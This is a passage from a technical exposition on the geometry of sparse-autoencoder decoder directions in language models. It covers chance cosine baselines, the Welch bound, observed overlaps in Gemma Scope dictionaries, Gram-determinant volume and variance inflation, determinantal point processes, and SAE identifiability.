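Choosing a metric fixes the cosine between two decoder directions, but whether that cosine is large depends on the number of dimensions and on how many directions share them. A cosine of 0.3, for example, corresponds to an angle of 72.5°. Two arrows on paper at that angle are most of the way to perpendicular, but between two decoder directions in a language model, a cosine of 0.3 is far too large to arise by chance.

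Under the Euclidean metric, short calculations give the cosines expected between random directions and a lower limit on the overlaps in any dictionary.

### Random directions

If two unit vectors u and v are each equally likely to point anywhere in d-dimensional space, their cosine has mean 0 and variance 1/d. Rotating both vectors together leaves their cosine unchanged, so we can rotate them until u lies along the first axis. The cosine is then v's first coordinate, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so its mean is 0. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. Because the mean is 0, this average is the variance.

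For Gemma-2-2B, where d = 2,304, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/48, or about 0.021. The angle between them is typically about 1.2° from a right angle.

The largest cosine expected by chance grows with the size of the dictionary. With p = 16,384 latents, each latent has 16,383 possible partners. The cosine between random directions is nearly normal with standard deviation 1/48, and a normal variable exceeds its mean by 3.84 standard deviations about once in 16,384 draws. The nearest neighbour of a random direction therefore has a cosine of about 3.84/48 = 0.08. Among all 134 million pairs in the dictionary, the largest cosine expected by chance is about 0.12.

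These maxima grow very slowly with the width of the dictionary. The probability that a random cosine exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−dt²/2), so the nearest neighbour's cosine grows roughly as √(2 ln p / d). At this size the formula gives 0.09, which is a little high. The number of random directions one can add before any two exceed a fixed cosine grows exponentially with d. Elhage and colleagues cite this to explain how a network could store many more features than it has dimensions, and *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections* (2014) relies on it to build word vectors from random ones.

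In 2,304 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is 14.4 standard deviations above the mean for random pairs. The probability that any of the 134 million random pairs reaches it is below 1 in 10⁴⁰. But two directions with this cosine are not very similar. The squared cosine is the share of one unit vector's squared length that lies along the other. This share is 9% for a cosine of 0.3, about 200 times the 0.04% for a typical random pair, and the remaining 91% is at right angles to the other vector.

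The baseline also has to match how a researcher picked the pair. The nearest neighbour of a given latent should be compared with 0.08, and the closest pair in the whole dictionary with 0.12. Comparing either with 0.02 would make chance alignment look like structure.

### The Welch bound

Training might spread the directions more evenly than chance would. The usual measure of this is coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two different directions. *Game of Sloanes* (2019) calls a set of vectors with the smallest possible coherence a Grassmannian frame. Such sets are hard to find, but Welch proved a simple lower bound on coherence in 1974, which *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere* (2016) applies to dictionaries.

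The limit follows from the Gram matrix G. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to p. At most d of them are nonzero, since the directions span at most d dimensions. The squared entries of G add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues all equal p/d, and then it is p²/d. Subtracting the p diagonal entries and dividing by the p(p − 1) entries that remain gives

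average of cos² ≥ (p²/d − p) / (p(p − 1)) = (p − d) / (d(p − 1))

The largest absolute cosine is at least as large as the root of this average, so for p > d

coherence ≥ √((p − d) / (d(p − 1)))

This is the Welch bound, a lower limit on both the largest overlap and the root-mean-square overlap. It sets no upper limit on overlap, and individual pairs can still be orthogonal.

For three directions in a plane the bound is 0.5, and directions pointing from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners reach it. For five directions in a plane the bound is 0.61, but even the best arrangement has pairs with an absolute cosine of 0.81. An arrangement can reach the bound only if every pair has the same absolute cosine, and for many values of p and d no such arrangement exists.

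For p = 16,384 and d = 2,304 the bound is 0.019. Wider dictionaries in the same space compare as follows:

| Width p | Welch bound | Typical random cosine | Nearest neighbour by chance | Largest of all pairs by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.019 | 0.021 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 65,536 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

The typical random cosine is only 8% above the Welch bound at the smallest width, and the two are practically equal at the largest. Training can therefore hardly push the root-mean-square overlap below its random level, although it could still reduce the largest overlaps. Crowding also cannot explain a root-mean-square overlap well above 0.021, because the overlap that is unavoidable with this many directions is only about as large as that of random directions.

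Coherence matters partly because a low value guarantees that a sparse code can be recovered from the sum it produces. Roughly, this type of guarantee requires the number of active latents times the coherence to be below 1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the Welch bound restricts such guarantees to codes with about √d active latents. Here that means about 50 at best, and about 8 for a random dictionary, whose coherence is 0.12. A code that fails this test may still be recoverable, because other conditions can guarantee recovery for less sparse codes. Good spacing alone doesn't ensure recovery. For example, the three directions of the equilateral triangle add up to zero, so activating all three equally gives the same result as activating none.

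Coherence also ignores sign. Two latents with opposite directions have a coherence of 1, the worst possible value, even though a nonnegative code can use them without trouble as long as they are not active together.

### Overlaps in trained dictionaries

*Feature Geometry* compares trained decoder directions with random ones at the size used above. It uses dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with 16,384 latents for the residual stream at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. For each dictionary, it computes the cosine of every pair of directions and looks at those above 0.1 or below −0.1. Random directions would put about 200 of the 134 million pairs in that range, and the trained dictionaries have many more. The excess is small in the first and last layers and largest in the middle ones.

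The same comparison for Gemma-2-9B covers SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of both the original model and the version trained to follow instructions. Features from the instruction-trained version were slightly more clustered at layers 9 and 31 and clearly less clustered at layer 20. Three layers of one model are weak evidence, and the difference could come from the SAEs rather than the training, since each version of the model has its own SAEs.

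Features from an image model depart from chance in a similar way. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, whose activations have 768 dimensions. At this size, the typical random cosine and the Welch bound are both about 0.036. Training made the initially random dictionary more coherent, and its pairwise cosines had heavier tails than those of a nearly orthogonal arrangement. This may be partly due to the SAE's design, which requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations. If those activations share a component, the decoder directions will tend to share it too.

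Fel and colleagues made another comparison that is less open to that objection because its baseline comes from the same dictionary. For each of three tasks (classifying images, outlining objects and estimating depth), they picked the 100 latents that contributed most and found higher cosines within that set than within random subsets of the dictionary. A component common to all directions would raise the cosines in both, so the difference suggests that overlap is related to what the latents are used for.

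Fel and colleagues also found pairs of latents with a cosine near −1 that represent opposite ends of one property. An SAE needs two latents for such a property because its activations cannot be negative. They warn that clustering by cosine may treat these pairs as unrelated. But two latents with a decoder cosine near −1 are not necessarily opposites. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), which studies latents that are active on a large share of tokens, uses a stricter score that is close to 1 only if the encoder directions are nearly opposite as well.

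### An uneven spread of directions

Heavy tails could come from a few unusually close pairs or from the shape of the whole dictionary. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) examined the shape in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They treated the decoder directions of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B as a cloud of points and computed the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which are the cloud's variances along its principal axes. If the directions were random, these variances would be nearly equal.

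The 100 largest eigenvalues of the decoder directions fell off approximately as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. These slopes imply that the largest eigenvalue is about 9 times the hundredth at layer 12 and about 3 times at the other two layers. For 16,384 random directions in the same space, random matrix theory predicts a ratio of only about 1.1. The eigenvalues of the model's own activations fell more slowly than those of the decoder directions, so the dictionary does not simply reproduce the spread of the activations. Li and colleagues do not identify the cause.

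An uneven spectrum raises the overlaps throughout the dictionary. In the derivation of the Welch bound, the average squared cosine was smallest when the nonzero eigenvalues of the Gram matrix were equal, and any inequality among them increases it. (Li and colleagues subtract the mean direction first and the Gram matrix does not, so the two spectra can differ slightly.) One can express the effect as an effective number of dimensions,

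(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

which equals d if all the eigenvalues are the same. Suppose that the slope of −0.47 held along all 2,304 axes, which goes well beyond the 100 that Li and colleagues fitted. The effective number of dimensions would be about 1,200. Random directions from such a cloud would have a typical cosine of about 0.029 instead of 0.021, and a nearest neighbour at about 0.11 instead of 0.08.

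A nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.11 would therefore be surprising under an isotropic baseline, which has no preferred directions, but ordinary for this cloud. A cosine of 0.3 would still be about ten times the typical value. Random directions with the same covariance as the dictionary are the right baseline for testing whether a particular pair is unusually close. The isotropic baseline is better for testing whether the dictionary has any structure at all, because matching the covariance builds part of that structure into the baseline.

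### Why independent features spread apart

The idea that feature directions should be nearly orthogonal comes largely from toy models. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features f into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. If wᵢ is the direction for feature i, the rebuilt value is

f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢᵀwⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ)

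where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum over j is the interference from other features. When only feature j is active, f̂ᵢ should be zero. If wᵢ and wⱼ have a negative inner product, ReLU removes the interference at no cost. If the inner product is positive, the network needs a negative bias bᵢ to remove it, and that bias also weakens the response to feature i itself. Training therefore pushes independent features apart and favours negative overlaps over positive ones.

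When features were equally important and independent, their directions formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Many of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electric charges that repel one another settle on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that each feature receives. For unit vectors, this share is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared cosines with all features, including itself. It is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. All three equal d/p, the share each feature gets when the average squared cosine is at its minimum.

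When the features are independent, it does not matter which of them end up as neighbours or opposites. They overlap because the space is crowded, and which ones overlap carries no information about the data.

Correlated features were arranged differently. Elhage and colleagues put features into sets whose members were always active together, though at independent strengths. With two sets of two features in a plane, the members of each set became orthogonal. With three sets of two, the plane had too few dimensions for this, so the members of each set lay side by side. With still less capacity, the two features in a set merged into a single direction that represented their sum. Features that were never active together tended to point in opposite directions.

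A larger version had two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Directions within each set were almost orthogonal, so nearly all the overlap was between unrelated features from different sets. Features that are often active together also interfere often if their directions overlap, so separating them reduces error the most. A low cosine is therefore poor evidence that two features are unrelated.

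### When correlated features share directions

Related features in language models often cluster together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that this happens because interference can help. Suppose two words always appear together, and a network has one dimension for both, with weights w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2 and no bias. Each word contributes 1/2 to its own rebuilt value and 1/2 to the other's, so the network rebuilds both perfectly. The cosine between their directions is 1. If one word appeared alone, the network would rebuild both at 1/2, but that never happens in this data.

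This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, compared with 2 for two separate unit directions. More generally, if n features vary along only m independent axes, a network with m dimensions can reconstruct them exactly with a total squared weight of m. The arrangement that relies on ReLU to filter out interference needs about n. Weight decay, which penalises squared weights and is common in language-model training, therefore favours the overlapping solution.

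To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took 10,000 common words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the" and "of". Each training example recorded which of these words appeared in a stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. They trained the same kind of autoencoder as Elhage and colleagues on about 1.6 million examples. This network represents words and is not an SAE, but its true features are known.

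With 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but weight decay brought them back. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they appear together in the text. Words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards related months, so "December" in a passage helped the network rebuild "Christmas". No two months were orthogonal, yet a decoder without ReLU rebuilt them with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.98.

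The clearest evidence that interference helps comes from "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members. The network barely reconstructed any of these words when it received the word alone. On real passages the R² was above 0.5, and the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it. A negative bias and ReLU suppressed the word in similar passages where it did not appear.

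These results are compatible with those of Elhage and colleagues, whose correlated features became orthogonal rather than aligned. In those earlier experiments, features in a set varied independently in strength, so merging them would have lost a lot of information. In ordinary text, a small number of common patterns account for much of the variation, so features can share directions with little loss. The arrangement also depends on the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve synthetic features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions the features lay on a circle, with six to ten they formed opposite pairs, and with twelve they became orthogonal.

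Constructive interference explains only part of their data. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear one. The experiments also use the same weights for encoding and decoding, and Prieto and colleagues do not offer a full theory of when each mechanism dominates. They do show that an efficient network need not space its features evenly. The heavier tails in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of a poor model or a poor SAE.

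### Telling the two kinds of overlap apart

Overlap can thus be incidental, because there are more directions than dimensions, or it can reflect relations in the data. A cosine of 0.02 between two latents could have either cause. For larger cosines, one can check whether the overlapping latents also activate together.

Li and colleagues checked this with an SAE of about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which latents were active in the same block of 256 tokens. For each pair they computed the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Pairs with higher cosines had higher phi coefficients than randomly chosen pairs, and the closest neighbours had the highest. The relationship was weaker at layer 0. It also held for whole clusters of latents.

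The wide window is important because two closely related latents could never activate on the same token. If their directions are similar, a sparse code will often use only one of them on a given token, since using both would be wasteful. Counting their activations over a passage can still show that they belong to the same subject.

Even over passages, counting only the pair can mislead. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the Gram matrix of word vectors from co-occurrence counts. Let r be how often two words appear near each other, divided by how often they would if they were independent. In simple word-embedding models with enough dimensions, the inner product of the two vectors is approximately

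(r − 1) / (½(r + 1))

Words that appear together twice as often as chance have an inner product of about 0.67, and words that appear together half as often as chance have one of about −0.67. How often two month names appear together, relative to chance, depends mainly on how far apart the months are in the year. Karkada and colleagues use this to derive the circle formed by the month vectors. The predicted Gram matrices closely matched those of word vectors trained on Wikipedia and of representations inside a large language model.

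They then removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. The circle survived in word vectors of moderate dimension, because many other words also vary with the season and their co-occurrence with the months preserves it. So two features can have overlapping directions because they occur with the same other features, even if they never occur together. A better test would compare how each latent co-occurs with all the others, and check whether latents with similar profiles have similar directions.

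Retraining can also help separate incidental overlaps between features from overlaps that come from the data. The incidental ones should change from one training run to the next, while the others should return. Retraining only the SAE is not enough, because two SAEs for the same language model could both reproduce an arbitrary arrangement that the model happened to learn. Comparing language models trained on the same text from different random weights is a stronger test.

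Some structure matters even though it would fail every test based on co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the bearing from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no cities were correlated in the data. The network still arranged them as a map, because the task requires their coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those directions.

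## The volume spanned by a set of features

A cosine compares two directions, but an SAE reconstructs each activation from many at once. With 40 active latents, all 780 pairwise cosines can be small even though the 40 directions are linearly dependent, in which case different codes give the same reconstruction. Detecting this requires a number that depends on all the directions together, such as the volume they span.

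### Base times height

Two unit directions at an angle θ form two sides of a parallelogram with base 1 and height sin θ, so its area is sin θ. For the pair with an overlap of 0.8 in the first example, the area is √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. A third direction turns the parallelogram into a slanted box, whose volume is this area times the distance from the third direction's tip to the plane of the other two. Further directions extend the pattern. If hₖ is the distance from dₖ to the span of d₁, …, dₖ₋₁, with h₁ = 1, then n directions have the volume

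vol = h₁h₂⋯hₙ

The Gram matrix gives this product directly. Let S be a set of latents, D_S the matrix of their decoder directions and G_S = D_SᵀD_S. Each dₖ is the sum of a combination of the earlier directions and a remainder rₖ, which is orthogonal to all of them and has length hₖ. Replacing dₖ with rₖ subtracts multiples of earlier columns of G_S from column k, and does the same with the rows. Neither operation changes the determinant. Once every dₖ has been replaced, the Gram matrix is diagonal with entries h₁², …, hₙ², so

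vol² = det(G_S)

The order of the directions affects the individual heights but not the volume.

The Cholesky factorisation of G_S is LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular, with the heights on its diagonal. *Least Volume Analysis* (2024) uses this factorisation to prove that the determinant of such a matrix never exceeds the product of its diagonal entries. For unit directions that product is 1, so the volume lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only if all the directions are orthogonal. The volume is also the product of the singular values of D_S, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of G_S. *Fractal Cross Product* (Khan, hadj sahraoui and Belhaouari, 2026) recommends computing the volume from the singular values when the directions are nearly dependent, because evaluating the determinant directly then loses accuracy.

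### What pairwise cosines miss

Take two orthogonal directions d₁ and d₂, and put a third halfway between them:

d₃ = (d₁ + d₂)/√2

The closest pairs are 45° apart, with a cosine of 0.71. A search for duplicates with a threshold of, say, 0.9 finds nothing. For three unit directions with cosines a, b and c, the determinant is

det = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

Here the Gram determinant is 1 + 0 − 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The three directions lie in a plane, so they span no volume. The codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, √2) both reconstruct d₁ + d₂, so the latents that produced this activation cannot be identified from the activation alone.

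Because of the term 2abc, the determinant also depends on the signs of the cosines. Three directions whose cosines are all 0.5 have a determinant of 0.5 and a volume of 0.71. If the cosines are all −0.5, the determinant is 0, because the directions lie in a plane and point to the corners of the equilateral triangle from the toy models. A measure that uses only the squares or absolute values of the cosines gives the same result for both sets.

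Larger sets are easiest to work out when every pair has the same cosine c. The Gram matrix is then (1 − c)I + cJ, where J is a matrix of ones. The vector of ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + (n − 1)c, and the other n − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 − c. Multiplying them gives

det = (1 − c)ⁿ⁻¹(1 + (n − 1)c)

For n = 40 and c = 0.05, every pair is about 87° apart. The determinant is 0.95³⁹ × 2.95, or about 0.40, and the volume is about 0.63.

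Random directions again provide a baseline. When we add the kth random direction, the earlier ones already span k − 1 of the d dimensions, so its squared height averages 1 − (k − 1)/d. The product of these averages is the expected determinant. Forty random directions typically span a volume of about 0.84 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, but only about 0.60 in 768 dimensions. A volume of 0.63 would therefore be low for forty features in Gemma-2-2B, though ordinary in 768 dimensions.

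The formula also shows that a set of features can be linearly dependent even when all its cosines are small. The determinant is zero when c = −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.026 for n = 40. The 40 unit vectors then add up to zero, but no single pair would look unusual, because each pair is 91.5° apart, about 1.2 standard deviations from the mean for random pairs in 2,304 dimensions.

### Recovering the code

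Suppose we know the support S and want to estimate the activations from x = D_S z + e, where e is noise with variance σ² in every coordinate. Least squares chooses the code that minimises the squared reconstruction error, which gives

ẑ = G_S⁻¹D_Sᵀx

The errors in ẑ have the covariance matrix σ²G_S⁻¹, so the variance of coefficient i is σ² times the ith diagonal entry of G_S⁻¹. By Cramer's rule, this entry equals the determinant of the Gram matrix without latent i, divided by det(G_S). It is therefore a ratio of two squared volumes, and by the base-times-height rule it equals 1 divided by the squared distance from dᵢ to the span of the others. Let R²ᵢ be the share of the squared length of dᵢ that lies in that span. The squared distance is then 1 − R²ᵢ, so

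(G_S⁻¹)ᵢᵢ = 1/(1 − R²ᵢ)

Statisticians call this the variance inflation factor. For two latents with an overlap of 0.8, R² is 0.64 and the factor is 2.78, so the standard deviation of each coefficient is 1.67 times what it would be if the directions were orthogonal.

This calculation also explains the tilted encoder in the first example. Its vector (1, −4/3) is the least-squares readout for latent 1, and its length, 1.67, is the factor by which it amplifies noise. In general, the cosine between a latent's least-squares readout and its decoder direction is √(1 − R²ᵢ), which is 0.6 in the example. If trained encoders behave similarly, latents that overlap more with others should have encoder directions further from their decoder directions. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports this pattern, measuring overlap by each latent's highest similarity to any other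 latent. A trained encoder can match the least-squares readout only approximately, because it uses one fixed vector per latent, while the least-squares readout changes with which latents are active.

For the 40 directions with cosine 0.05, the variance inflation factor is only 1.035 for every latent, which adds less than 2% to the standard deviation. The volume of 0.63 makes the set look much worse because it compounds small losses of height across all 40 directions. For the set d₁, d₂, d₃, by contrast, R² is 1 for each latent and the factor is infinite. The sparsity rule then determines which of the two codes is used. An L1 penalty favors d₃ alone, because its activation of √2 is smaller than the total of 2 for d₁ and d₂.

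### Other summaries of the Gram matrix

The volume combines all the singular values into one product. Researchers also use the smallest singular value, the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) and the effective rank. If λₖ are the eigenvalues of G_S, which add up to n, and pₖ = λₖ/n, then one common definition is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

This measure is n when the n directions are orthogonal and 1 when they all coincide. The effective number of dimensions used earlier for the Gemma dictionaries serves the same purpose but depends only on the squared pairwise cosines.

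The measures can disagree, as these sets of 40 unit directions show:

| Set of 40 directions | Volume | Smallest singular value | Condition number | Effective rank | Largest variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orthogonal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Every cosine 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.8 | 38.7 | 1.03 |
| One pair at 0.775, the rest orthogonal | 0.63 | 0.47 | 2.8 | 39.3 | 2.5 |
| Every cosine −1/39 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 39 | infinite |

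The two sets in the middle have the same volume, although one has overlap across 780 pairs and the other has it in a single pair. The volume is suited to questions about the whole code. Under the noise model above, the size of the region of plausible codes is proportional to 1/vol, so a small volume means a large joint uncertainty. The volume does not show which latents are responsible.

The smallest singular value is the smallest change in the reconstruction that a unit-length change in the activations can produce. If it is near zero, some combination of activations almost cancels in the reconstruction, so noise can change that combination a lot with little effect on the output. Variance inflation identifies the latents involved.

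The condition number limits how much a relative error in the activation can grow in the code. It can be large because the directions share a component, even when no combination of them nearly cancels. With 1,000 directions whose pairwise cosines are all 0.05, the condition number is about 7.3, but the smallest singular value is still 0.97.

Effective rank is a rough count of the independent directions in a set. It remains at 39 in the last row of the table, which is a good description of 40 directions that fill 39 dimensions evenly. But it is a misleading guide to whether the code is unique.

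### Set size, metric and whole dictionaries

Volumes of sets of different sizes are not directly comparable, because each added unit direction multiplies the volume by a height of at most 1. In 2,304 dimensions, 200 random directions typically have a volume of only about 0.012, even though the last one has less than 9% of its squared length in the span of the others. Taking the nth root, where n is the number of directions, gives an average height per direction and removes most of the effect. This average still falls as the set grows, because more of each later direction tends to lie in the span of the earlier ones. Comparing a set with random sets of the same size corrects for both effects.

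Changing the metric also changes the volume. To compute the volume under a positive definite matrix M, we rescale the directions to unit length in that metric and take the square root of the determinant of their new Gram matrix. For example, the earlier orthogonal pair, whose cosine is 0.6 under M = diag(4, 1), goes from a volume of 1 to 0.8. Only a volume of zero is the same under every positive definite metric. For code recovery, a natural choice is M = N⁻¹, where N is the noise covariance, because ordinary least squares under this metric gives the best linear unbiased estimate of the code.

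A whole dictionary has volume zero whenever p is larger than d, because its directions cannot all be independent. Adding a multiple of the identity avoids the zero:

log det(I + αG) = Σ ln(1 + αλₖ)

where α is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Zero eigenvalues now add nothing to the sum instead of making the determinant zero. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026) scores robotics datasets with log det(K + μI), where K is a matrix of similarities between recordings. For sets of a fixed size, this differs from the formula above, with α = 1/μ, only by a constant.

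This quantity has a direct interpretation in terms of volume. *DiverseFlow* (2025) uses the identity that det(I + L) equals the sum of det(L_S) over all subsets S, where the empty set counts as 1. Setting L = αG gives

det(I + αG) = Σ_S α^|S| vol(S)²

where |S| is the number of latents in S. For d₁, d₂ and d₃ with α = 1, the empty set contributes 1, the three single directions contribute 3, the pairs contribute 1 + 0.5 + 0.5, and the full set contributes 0. The total is 6, compared with 8 for three orthogonal directions.

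When α is small, the formula depends almost entirely on squared pairwise cosines, so it misses much of what makes volume useful. When α is large, it behaves like the ordinary log determinant on linearly independent sets.

When applied to a whole dictionary, the formula can also give a high score to redundant features. It is highest when the d nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, as they are, for example, when the dictionary consists of several copies of an orthonormal basis. Such a dictionary would score higher than a random one of the same size. The formula is therefore more useful for small groups of latents, such as those active on a single input.

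### Selecting a diverse set

Volume can also help someone choose a few latents to inspect from a large dictionary without picking near-copies. A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets that favours variety. A common form gives each subset S a probability proportional to det(L_S), where L is a positive semidefinite matrix of similarities. Including one item makes similar items less likely to appear, as Kulesza and Taskar (2012) explain in *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning*. They use DPPs to choose images for a search page, sentences for a news summary and non-overlapping human poses in pictures. Physicists had already used DPPs to model particles that repel one another.

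The matrix L can also include how useful each item is. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) represents item i by qᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is a direction and qᵢ is a quality score. If φᵢ has unit length, the determinant splits into

det(L_S) = (product of qᵢ² over S) × vol(S)²

For SAE latents, φᵢ could be the decoder direction and qᵢ the latent's average activation. Suppose latents A and B each have quality 2 and their overlap is 0.95, while C has quality 1 and is orthogonal to both. The set {A, B} scores 16 × 0.0975 = 1.56 and {A, C} scores 4, so C is the better addition to A despite its lower quality, because B mostly repeats A.

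A DPP never selects two identical directions together, since any set that contains both has determinant zero. *Negative Dependence as a toolbox for machine learning* (2025) uses this property to prune neural networks, so that the sample never contains two equivalent neurons. A DPP would also never select d₁, d₂ and d₃ together, although it could select any two of them.

Finding the set with the largest determinant is NP-hard, as Xu (2026) notes in *Spectral Certificates and Projection-DPP Rounding for Determinantal MAP Selection*. A greedy method starts with the highest-quality latent and repeatedly adds the latent whose quality multiplied by its distance from the span of those already chosen is largest. One can compare the result with an upper bound that Xu discusses, which is that the determinant for any k items is at most the product of the k largest eigenvalues of L. For SAE directions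 of equal quality, this bound is usually too loose to help, because the leading eigenvalues of an overcomplete dictionary are well above 1, while the determinant cannot exceed 1.

A DPP based on decoder directions selects latents that contribute different vectors to the reconstruction, but these latents may still activate on the same inputs. Since L can be any positive semidefinite matrix, a researcher could instead build it from the correlations between the latents' activations.

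### How a determinant pushes directions apart

During training, one could maximise log det(G_S) or minimise a pairwise penalty such as the sum of squared cosines. For two directions with cosine c, log det(G_S) is ln(1 − c²), whose slope has magnitude 2c/(1 − c²), while the slope of c² is 2c. The two magnitudes are almost equal at c = 0.1, but at c = 0.9 they are 9.5 for the log determinant and 1.8 for the pairwise penalty.

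With three directions the difference can be much larger. If d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal and d₃ is tilted out of their plane by an angle φ, the squared cosines add up to cos²φ and the determinant is sin²φ. Increasing φ reduces the pairwise penalty at a rate of sin 2φ and raises log det at a rate of 2/tan φ. At a tilt of 5° these rates are 0.17 and 22.9. As d₃ approaches the plane, the first rate falls to zero while the second grows without bound. When d₃ lies in the plane, log det is minus infinity and its gradient is undefined.

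Lee, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion*, derive a similar result for any number of items. They compare log det(G + εI), where ε is a small positive number that keeps the logarithm finite, with a plain sum of pairwise similarities. For n items, the ratio of the two gradients' sizes, with respect to the entries of G, is

(2/√(n(n − 1))) × √(Σ 1/(λₖ + ε)²)

As an eigenvalue approaches zero, its term dominates the sum, so the determinant's gradient is largest when the set is closest to linear dependence. With 40 items and a very small ε, this gradient is certain to exceed the pairwise penalty's once the smallest eigenvalue falls below about 0.05. A pairwise penalty that gives more weight to close pairs would change the comparison, although the tilted example shows that squaring the cosines does not remove the problem.

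Lee and colleagues tested the idea on image generators, which often produce nearly identical pictures from the same prompt. They compared three objectives for making a batch of pictures more varied, keeping the rest of the method fixed. On both benchmarks, classifiers trained on the generated pictures were most accurate when the objective was the log determinant. The choice of objective therefore matters for generating pictures, but this result may not carry over to SAEs, which are also trained for reconstruction and sparsity.

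### What researchers have measured in SAEs

No published study seems to compute the determinant of groups of SAE decoder directions. Most published measurements of overlap use pairwise cosines, either the cosine between a latent and its closest neighbour or the distribution of cosines over all pairs. A few studies examine sets of more than two directions in other ways.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, come closest to the question of code recovery. They use a condition from compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property, which requires

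(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code z. Equivalently, the eigenvalues of G_S must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ for every small enough set S. No one can check every set in a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for the union of any two supports that occur in the data. They prove that, if the reconstruction error is small and the supports vary enough, two SAEs that meet the condition learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents. Low error alone isn't enough. For some dictionaries, they show, a second encoder can reconstruct the data to the same accuracy while using different latents.

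Their measurements use a simpler score, the average of (λₖ − 1)² over the eigenvalues of G_S. For unit directions, this equals the sum of the squared cosines over all ordered pairs of distinct latents, divided by the number of latents, so it is a pairwise measure. Three directions with pairwise cosines of 0.5 get the same score as three with pairwise cosines of −0.5, even though only the second set is linearly dependent. In a set of 80 latents, an eigenvalue of zero adds only 1/80, or 0.0125, to the score.

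Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on the language model Pythia-160M, whose activations have 768 dimensions. For each input, they measured the overlap among the 80 latents with the largest encoder scores. This overlap averaged 0.183 for a standard TopK SAE, compared with an expected 79/768, or about 0.10, for random directions. The typical cosine within these sets was about 0.048 instead of 0.036. This modest excess doesn't show how close any set came to linear dependence. Even for 80 random directions in this space, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix range from about 0.46 to 1.75.

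They also added the score to the training loss of an SAE that allows negative activations, which lowered the score from 0.183 to 0.114. To test code recovery, they matched the latents of independently trained SAEs and compared the supports on the same inputs, measuring overlap as the number of latents in both supports divided by the number in either. On the language model, the average overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.47 when a separate algorithm chose the latents one by one and refitted them by least squares, but fell from 0.63 to 0.53 with the SAEs' own encoders. On the image model DINOv2, it rose with both methods. Better-conditioned directions thus made the codes easier to recover in principle, but the language model SAEs' encoders did not recover them more consistently.

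*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* measures whole dictionaries by their leverage, which for latent i is

ℓᵢ = dᵢᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹dᵢ

The leverages add up to d. If we add up the squared volumes of every set of d latents, ℓᵢ is the share of the total that comes from sets containing latent i. A latent with low leverage is hard to read out linearly, because if its readout responds with strength 1 to its own direction, the squared cross-talk from all the other latents adds up to at least 1/ℓᵢ − 1.

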